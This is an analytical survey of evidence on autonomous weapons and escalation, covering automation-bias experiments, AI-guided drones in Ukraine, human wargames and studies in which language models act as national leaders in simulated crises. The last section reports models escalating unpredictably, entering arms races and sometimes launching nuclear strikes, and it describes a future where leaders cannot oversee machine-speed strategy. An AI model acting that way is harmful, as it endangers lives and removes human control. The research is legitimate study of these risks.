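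The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. They made 972 decisions, 12 each, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The researchers think the trainees relied on what they saw in the clips. A Patriot crew in 2003 had no video of the aircraft and depended on what the system displayed. Without independent evidence, a supervisor may have no grounds to doubt a wrong label.

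### A minimum decision time

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The five-second figure comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. According to ARI, drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and extra time helped noticeably until about seven seconds.

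Such a rule would prevent attacks that happen before anyone could react. It would also make an army justify removing a person from the decision. But ARI itself argues that supervision loses its meaning when the whole engagement takes ten seconds or less, so five seconds is a very low minimum. An operator who spent five seconds on each target could still approve 720 an hour. ARI acknowledges that supervisors also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation.

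If 100 drones each find a target at the same moment and each waits five seconds, a lone supervisor has a twentieth of a second per target. The law would therefore have to guarantee each supervisor enough time per decision, rather than require a delay in each weapon. It would also have to state what happens if the supervisor doesn't answer, because a supervisor has only a veto if the weapon then fires.

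Defensive systems need an exemption because a five-second wait can use up all the time available. In the earlier example of a ship attacked by a fast missile, the crew had only about four seconds to decide. But the exemption would probably cover Patriot, whose accidents are part of ARI's case for the rule.

Lawmakers could narrow the exemption by basing it on the time available instead of the type of weapon. The system would need approval to shoot at a slow drone two minutes away, but could fire at a fast missile without it. This would help in many cases, though the estimate of the time left depends on how the software identifies the target. If the software mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile, it may also calculate that there is too little time to get approval.

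The aircraft experiment does not show how much a few extra seconds would help. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. To test a minimum decision time, researchers would need to use the same images and advice with different time limits and measure how often people stopped a wrong attack.

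### How well the experiments match real crews

Some laboratory results probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to get through many tasks quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. The studies are few and mostly from civilian fields, but they are a reason not to assume that an experienced air defence crew will behave like online workers.

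Other features of the experiments could make supervision look easier than it is. In the aircraft task, people answered before the AI did, and their answer stood unless they changed it. A person on the loop usually sees the machine's decision first and has to act to reverse it. None of the experiments with cadets, Israeli personnel or Australian trainees had participants supervise a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it.

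The advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon in service might be right hundreds of times in a row. An earlier review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make fewer mistakes, but each one may be harder for a supervisor to catch. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how attention fades during a night shift.

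Real crews also have colleagues who may spot a mistake or may all repeat it, and they follow procedures that others designed. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, warns that AI can narrow a commander's options long before the commander knows there is a choice to make. An experiment in which participants approve or reject a single target cannot detect this, because the experimenter has already narrowed the options.

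A more realistic experiment would put trained crews at their own consoles for full shifts, with the system making hundreds of correct classifications and one or two wrong ones. The Army's 2006 trial of new Patriot software, in which simulated fratricides remained common, came closer to those conditions than a short survey does.

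## What current wars show about autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine involves conditions that laboratory experiments on operators lack, including exhausted crews, real jamming and an enemy trying to fool the software. But nobody in a war keeps a neutral record of every attempt, as an experimenter would. Most of the figures come from armies that want to protect morale and manufacturers that want to sell their products.

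Both sides' interest in drones with machine vision was growing by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank. By 2026 both were using AI guidance widely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that such software has worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. Both armies are also testing drones that pick their own targets.

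### Terminal guidance

In a typical attack, a surveillance drone finds a target and a pilot flies an attack drone towards it by video. When the target appears on the screen, the pilot marks it. The software stores what the marked part of the image looks like, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers to keep that match in the centre. The software runs on the drone, so the attack can continue when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

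Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which retells another New York Times report, describes one such attack near Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village in the Kharkiv region. A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there. One Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. Then another pilot, called Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter made by a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa selected the target and pressed a button to hand control to the software. He lost contact during the approach, but the Bumblebee kept correcting its course and speed. A second drone filmed it hitting the building, though nobody knows whether it hit any of the soldiers inside.

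A drone can also lose its link without being jammed. The Hornet, a longer-range Ukrainian attack drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal and can lose the satellite in a steep dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider this, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Interceptor drones use similar guidance against Russia's Shahed attack drones. An operator locks on to the Shahed and the interceptor flies the rest of the way by itself, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

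Once the link to the operator is lost, nobody can call off the attack. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. The attack is unsupervised during that time, but the period is short and begins only after a person has seen the target.

### Hit rates

Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* quotes Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at CSIS, who found that AI-equipped drones can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target, compared with eight or nine without AI. If the objective is a single hit, the hit rate per drone rises from about 12% to between 50% and 100%.

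Software could produce an improvement of that size even if it aims no better than a pilot. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 70% of attacks, and pilots hit 60% of the time when the link holds. Without guidance software, 18% of attacks succeed (0.3 × 0.6). If the software also hits 60% of the time but doesn't need the link, the success rate rises to 60%. Without jamming, the same software would add nothing. Interpreting a hit rate therefore requires knowing the amount of jamming, the kind of target and the distance at which the pilot locked on. "Can often" also doesn't specify how often the drones needed more than two attempts.

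In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, published the results of a more controlled test. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies took part. Each had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the vehicle twice. Six passed and were recommended for procurement, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

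Six passes out of seven sounds like a success rate of 86%, but two hits in three attempts is a forgiving standard. A drone with hit probability p passes with probability:

P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78% of the time. If all seven drones had a true hit rate of 70%, at least six would pass just over half the time. The test was useful for weeding out bad products, but it could not show that the good ones rarely miss. The published scenario also didn't include jamming, decoys, fog or civilian vehicles on the road.

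The ministry added that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number or count of attempts. Hits would also rise tenfold if Ukraine sent ten times as many guided drones with the same accuracy. The figure shows rapid adoption, which fits the ministry's statement that its forces attack targets with more than 70 models of systems with AI and computer vision. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) adds that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. The Bumblebee's manufacturer reports more than 1,000 combat missions, a count of flights rather than hits.

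Official counts can also be too high. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked parked bombers. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to finish the planned route. American officials told Reuters that week that the attack had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Outsiders could check Ukraine's count because satellites can photograph large bombers on an airfield, but they can't check a reported hit on a truck on a forest road in this way.

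Combat videos are worse evidence than official counts. Suppose a unit makes 100 guided attacks, hits with 40 of them and posts 15 of the hits online. Viewers see a 100% hit rate when the real rate was 40%. With terminal guidance, a drone can also attack after losing its link, but it then sends back no picture of the impact. Unless another drone is watching, the pilot may not know whether the attack succeeded, and a unit that wants credit has a reason to assume it did.

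### Failures

Armies rarely publish their weapons' failures, so much less is publicly known about failures than about successes. The public record contains some individual cases, a few complaints and several warnings, but no figures for how often autonomous weapons lose their lock on a target or attack the wrong one.

The most detailed case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone was apparently looking for propane tanks. It failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Other drones in the attack did not detonate.

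The failure was in the flying, and nothing suggests that the software mistook one object for another. Even software that recognised objects perfectly would have been searching for a fuel tank at a petrol station. The three deaths are evidence of what people may choose to attack with such weapons, but they provide little evidence about brittle target recognition.

Residents of Zaporizhzhia have since begun to hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from drone cameras, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report on the Slovenian site 24ur. The sheets are an inexpensive test of distribution shift, that is, of whether the drones can recognize tanks that look different from those in their training data. They may work until Russia adds pictures of covered tanks to that data, but a drone that cannot find a tank may hit something else.

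In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's AI-equipped Altius drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets. However, a crash can have many causes besides faulty target recognition, and the Altius still had an operator.

Mykhailo Fedorov, while he was Ukraine's defence minister, wanted machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, relaying a New York Times profile of him, reports that some commanders objected more broadly that a quick move to unmanned fighting was out of touch with the reality of muddy trenches. It describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as still in its infancy and most useful for helping a pilot spot targets such as a camouflaged tank in a forest.

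An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error on a 200-kilometre flight could make an autonomous drone dangerous to friendly troops or civilians. This failure is plausible, but he was not describing an actual incident.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The Russian V2U is the best-known drone said to search for targets by itself. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* describes how analysts identified its parts from crashed examples. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that in the V2Us they examined, Ukrainian specialists found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but no equipment for communicating with an operator. People who watched V2Us in flight reported that the drones kept going through jamming, picked targets and flew in groups,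 apparently using painted markings to keep track of each other.

The Zaporizhzhia drones were a different model, the cheap Molniya. They had cameras but no antennas, and nobody detected radio signals from the group of about six that included the fatal one. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One of the computers was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

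The evidence is good but incomplete. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons. Even on their account, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose the tank, which is a narrower decision than searching a city for something to hit.

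The most dramatic case from Ukraine rests on much less evidence. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever the software found. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the interview, reports that the drones sent back no video. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

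Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not at the test, and he did not name the unit that carried it out. There is no recording of the attacks, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about them. On a busy front, artillery or other drones could have killed the same soldiers. He said the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, a year earlier than his date implies. He may have meant a smaller attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the claim as unconfirmed.

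After leaving office, Fedorov said more generally that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. He was in a position to know, but he was also a keen promoter of autonomous weapons and had compared their importance to that of nuclear weapons.

| Case | Main evidence | How well it supports autonomous target choice |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | Recovered hardware and observed behaviour | Well for attacks without an operator; less well for how the drone chooses |
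| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Recovered hardware, code and reporters' photographs | Best of these cases, but Ukrainian officials are the source for the code |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Former minister's statement | Moderately, from an informed but interested source |
| "Terminator mode" | Manufacturer's second-hand account | Weakly |
| Hornet | Outside analysts and a former drone operator | Unclear, because their accounts differ |

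The accounts of the Hornet show how hard it is to classify a weapon in daily use. Zhluktenko cited it as an example of a drone that holds a target after losing contact with its operator, and said that people still largely choose the targets. But Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, described Ukraine launching hundreds of Hornets towards a general area more than 100 miles away and letting AI direct them to the military targets they find. His description comes from a BBC report quoted in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Both men may be right, if crews use the drone in different ways.

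Close to the front, almost every moving vehicle is military, but the Hornet attacks supply vehicles on routes to Crimea, where civilian lorries also drive. A count of destroyed Russian trucks does not show how many civilian lorries the Hornet has hit.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

If a drone has no antenna, nobody was steering it at the end of its flight, but its software did not necessarily choose the target. The drone could have been using a camera and a computer to compare the ground with stored pictures and reach a point that a person picked before launch, much as some cruise missiles have done for decades. Investigators need the software to tell which happened, and most armies will encrypt it once they realise that the enemy is reading it.

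Investigators could also wrongly assume that a person chose the target. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to June 2025. The radio would have allowed an operator to choose the target, but a working link does not prove that anyone used it. To find out, investigators would need a record of any commands the operator sent, as well as the wreckage.

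Rules and product descriptions do not make clear what a person decides either. Ukraine's ministry says that a person decides to use AI guidance, which could mean choosing one vehicle or sending a drone to search a whole district. Company representatives at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that Ukraine forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. Presumably they meant the decision to attack, since they can hardly have meant terminal guidance, which the same government recommends for purchase.

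Advertising blurs the terms further. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announces the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot, but describes the tested system as autonomous navigation. A robot that navigates on its own but leaves the shooting to a person is not an autonomous weapon.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and finds human oversight still critical in decisions to attack. That is close to the safest reading of the Ukrainian evidence, though the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that fully autonomous warfare has come closer since then, at least for fixed targets with a distinctive shape.

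### The Middle East and Sudan

The AI systems that attract the most attention in the Middle East are decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. Israel's Lavender and Gospel process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude in operations against Iran in 2026. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Claude reportedly helped assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battlefield situations, all within the Maven Smart System, a military decision-making platform.

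To find out whether such a system contributed to a wrongful death, an investigator would look at how long each officer took to approve a recommendation and what evidence the officer saw, rather than at whether a drone could recognise a truck.

The most familiar autonomous functions in the region are defensive. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile about a mile away. Phalanx can search, track and fire by itself, but it also has a mode in which a sailor authorises the shot, so the engagement alone does not prove that the gun fired autonomously.

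In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use drones heavily. A drone strike alone is not evidence of autonomy, because long-range drones can fly to preset coordinates and pilots can steer smaller ones. Small Wars Journal wrote in August 2026 that the "Terminator mode" attack, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That claim omits the disputed Kargu-2 report from Libya, but it implies that no confirmed case from Gaza, Iran or Sudan had become public by then.

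### Whether an autonomous attack has widened a war

As far as public accounts show, none of the attacks described above widened a war. The Belfer Center warns that autonomous weapons could lead to unintended escalation, but it presents this as a risk for states to consider as they write rules.

The absence of a case of escalation is only mildly reassuring, because Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other every day with missiles, artillery and piloted drones. A mistaken strike on a petrol station could hardly start a war between them, and Ukraine had few ways to retaliate that it was not already using. An ongoing war therefore makes a wrongful attack less likely to draw an escalating response, for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Two navies facing each other in peacetime would have much more room to escalate.

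The war also provides little evidence about flash wars. An interceptor chasing a Shahed is one machine attacking another, but the Shahed does not shoot back, so the exchange ends there.

Countries outside the war are a better test of escalation, because they are still at peace. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, Poland asked for consultations with its allies, and Russia denied that it had targeted Poland. No fighting followed. The drones were not known to choose their own targets, and governments had days to decide what the incursion meant, so the episode is evidence about political restraint rather than autonomy.

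Even a long run of attacks without escalation would not rule out a serious risk. If 100 independent autonomous attacks in comparable crises all failed to widen the conflict, the chance of one doing so could still be as high as 3% per attack, at 95% confidence. There are almost no documented cases of autonomous attacks between states at peace with each other.

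## Wargames with human players

Because real cases are scarce, researchers have asked soldiers and officials to respond to invented crises in wargames. In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in a fictional conflict under rules set beforehand. Some wargames have opposing teams, while in others, called seminar games, a single team responds to a written scenario.

Most wargames are exploratory. Everyone gets the same information, and the organisers watch for decisions they did not expect. CNAS, a Washington think tank, ran one called Game of Drones to explore how different countries and groups might use drones, and whether they would use them differently from ordinary aircraft. In a game about space that War on the Rocks describes, players took some actions only to signal their intentions. The designers had left signalling out of their model and realised they had to add it.

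An exploratory game can't show what caused a decision, because there is no other version of the game to compare it with. If a crisis with drones escalates, the same players might have let it escalate with crewed aircraft. Researchers can test this by running the game several times, changing one detail between versions and assigning players to versions at random.

### RAND's deterrence game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the wargame most relevant to flash wars. In this exploratory game, forces used AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

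Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, illustrated the logic with a game of chicken in which one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve. A government that lets its weapons fire without approval likewise makes it harder for itself to back down.

Setting weapons to automatic mode to look determined only works if the rival knows about the setting and believes it, and a software setting is much harder to see than a driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The cumulative risk of an accident also grows the longer the mode stays on. If it carried a hypothetical 0.5% chance per day of a wrongful attack, a government that kept it on for 30 days would run about a 14% risk of at least one.

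RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An enemy who attacks a crewed ship has to kill people, and knows the victims' government will find their deaths hard to ignore. RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if an ally judges the commitment by the whole alliance, while an enemy considers what will happen if it attacks a particular ship.

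RAND's researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A captain might turn his ship away and switch off its targeting radar to show that he wants to stop, but software that ranks threats by distance and weapons might still treat the ship as a target. The argument is plausible, but RAND lists it as an implication it drew, not as an insight from the game itself.

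One game is enough to show that players can stumble into escalation this way, but it provides very little evidence of how often they would. An outcome seen in the only game played could have a true frequency as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Human players also can't play at machine speed, so someone has to decide how quickly the machines react and what they do. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended games with more scenarios.

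### Remote control as a weakness

A second RAND project looked at how well such machines fight. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company of American ground troops fights a Russian company. Participants played a baseline game and then one with AI, which added rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles.

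Compared with the autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. Players sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often openly used them as bait. The game shows how players adapt to jamming, and why a commander who keeps losing remote-controlled vehicles might ask for ones that need no radio link. It is not independent evidence of how much jamming matters, because the designers wrote vulnerability to jamming into the rules.

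This game provides no evidence about escalation, because the two sides were already fighting. Using robots as bait is still relevant to a crisis, because soldiers who would not send a crew to draw enemy fire may well send a machine, and the other side then has to decide whether to shoot.

### Lost drones and lost crews

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so the pilot's presence may not explain why Russia responded differently.

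In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience, randomly divided into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

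Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed plane (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
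| Feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Among the teams that lost a drone, one moved later flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for its drones and warned it would use force if Katunia attacked again. But the teams also joked about the loss, and an Army officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator."

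The teams that lost a crew spoke more angrily but also tried to limit the fighting. One team debated whether to move forces into position first, hit a single missile site or destroy a whole company of them. It chose to strike one site, using an aircraft that would fire from inside Dakastan.

If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they read, the chance that those three were the ones that read about a crew dying is 1 in 35. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference, but its size is much less certain. At 95% confidence, the true rate of strikes could be as high as 53% after a drone loss and as low as 37% after a crew's death. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical precision for the games and uses them mainly to learn how the players reasoned.

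He also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose one of five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a milder response when the aircraft was a drone than when it was a crewed plane, even if the pilot had been rescued. The officers therefore seem to have objected to any attack on a crewed aircraft, not only to one that killed the pilot.

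The Predator was a favourable case for restraint because it was unarmed and fairly cheap. One player called it "mostly disposable". An officer on the same team said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft they could send in special forces or bomb the wreckage. A pilot on the ground flew the Predator, so the experiment tested how people react to losing an uncrewed aircraft, not to autonomy.

### Later games

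In more recent games about autonomous weapons, the accident tends to be scripted. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025, in which the author played a Chinese general in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI fleet-defence system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of those on board. American politicians then called for revenge, and American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy.

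*Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports a more controlled game with 107 national security experts and compares their decisions with those of language models. In a fictional crisis between the United States and China, players had a new AI weapon that either fired automatically or only helped with targeting. The designers also varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. At a scripted point, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese personnel.

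Neither game reproduces or contradicts RAND's finding, because the designers decided in advance that the weapon would go wrong. The games can provide evidence about what people do after a wrongful attack, the last step from a recognition error to a wider war, but not about how likely the attack was.

Breaking Defense (2024) describes a wargame set six years in the future in the South China Sea, where an American carrier group supports the Philippines and both superpowers deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. In such a crisis, remote operators see much less than a crew on the spot would, even when the radio link works, and both sides believe that whoever strikes first has a great advantage. CNAS (2024) used a tabletop exercise in its work on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems, and suggested that the United States could benefit from adopting some of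 them even if China did not agree to do the same.

Lin-Greenberg's result has been reported again since 2022, probably from the same games. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, describes no team proposing strikes after losing a drone and every team doing so after losing a crewed aircraft, which exactly matches the results of the seven games. An independent repetition would be much stronger evidence, preferably with players from other countries, since his players and survey respondents were all on the American side. He recommends testing foreigners and civilian officials.

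### How far to trust the players

All these games have few runs, because senior people have little time. Their designers also decide what the weapons can do, what each side knows and when the crisis begins. They pick a dangerous moment because players would learn little from a patrol on which nothing happens. The share of games that end in escalation therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real patrols would escalate.

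Nobody dies in a wargame, which could distort the results in either direction. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take risks they would refuse in a real crisis. But players also don't face the grieving families or elections that might push a real government towards revenge. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Nixon decided against a strike. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew of four chose to strike.

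Leaders may also be more cautious with autonomous weapons than players are. The Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to limit their use if China blockaded Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. If so, a game in which players switch their weapons to automatic to look tough may exaggerate the danger. But Nixon had days to think, and a blockade also develops slowly, so neither case is much of a guide to a crisis in which a fleet expects to be attacked within minutes.

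### Why both findings can be right

RAND's players escalated by accident, while Lin-Greenberg's held back after losing a drone. The two results are compatible because Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk before anyone fired back. If the drone's escorts had returned fire automatically, the shooting would have continued before the officers agreed on a response, and their restraint could only have affected what happened afterward.

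People forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, but an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill people. If a patrol drone sinks a manned boat by mistake, the boat's government is in the same position as the teams in Lin-Greenberg's games that lost four airmen, and all of those teams wanted to strike. Evidence that the drone had malfunctioned might calm that government, but none of the games tested this.

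Restraint may also wear off. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. The team that threatened force if Katunia attacked again would have found it harder to ignore a second shootdown than the first. Timing also mattered in CSIS's crisis games, where gaps in players' knowledge of the rival's AI raised the risk of escalation only after fighting had begun. Horowitz (2026) argues that between nuclear powers, much also depends on how sure each side is that it could retaliate after a first strike.

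Drones can cause more incidents even if each one is safer. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", since governments can send them or shoot them down without attacking people. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate.

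The total risk depends on which effect is larger, and seven games are too few to show that. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many extra incidents to expect. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a study of whether military robots make leaders more willing to use force, still described the evidence as unclear.

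## Simulated crises with language models as decision-makers

Wargames with officials are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model can play dozens of games in the time it takes to bring a few officers together.

These studies test language models as advisers or simulated leaders, and don't test the software that guides most weapons. A drone's target recogniser scores an image for classes such as "truck" or "tank", whereas a language model in a simulation reads a description of a crisis and writes what its country does next. If GPT-4 orders a blockade in such a game, that is no evidence about whether a Patriot battery or a Bumblebee drone will attack the wrong target.

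The results would matter for weapons if armies put a language model higher up the chain of command, where it might recommend targets, draft rules of engagement or send out drones without anyone's approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American military programmes that use language models or probably will. The Pentagon wants one of them, Thunderforge, to draft operations plans and orders and test them in automated wargames, under human oversight. Thunderforge is therefore a decision-support system, and its effect on the use of weapons will depend on how carefully officers check its drafts.

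Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, considers a more extreme future in which rival governments let models plan strategy against each other, and leaders are afraid to step in because the moves come at machine speed. He ran scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the results suggested to him that even models aware of the risk of escalation can drift towards conflict, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

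### Eight nations and 27 actions

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They created eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, and had the same model run all eight. In each of 14 turns, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 available actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model then summarised the consequences. Some games began quietly, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

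The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. They scored each action on a scale from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. One nuclear attack outweighs 29 peace moves, so a model that is peaceful nearly all the time can still score badly.

All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the game began quietly. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulated nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

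GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models that had not gone through the usual training to produce more of the answers that human raters prefer. Rivera and colleagues expected it to behave less safely and reported its results separately, because companies do not normally offer such a model to customers. Its nuclear strikes are therefore weak evidence about the models that armies would buy.

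### Models compared with human experts

Rivera's simulations had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* makes that comparison, using the Taiwan Strait crisis in which a new AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese personnel. The latest version covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams, twice as many people as the first version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six in 80 games.

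Teams could choose from 21 actions over the whole game. For 16 of them, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a gap of 15 percentage points on an action could easily go undetected.

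The models were more likely than the experts to tell American forces to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only to help with targeting. GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions, was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon work fully automatically. Counting matches treats every action as equally important, so a model that agrees with experts about sanctions but not about opening fire would still get a good score.

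The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for real ones. Their discussions kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and the results did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A commander who asked such a model how six different advisers would react would get much the same opinion for each.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

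*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

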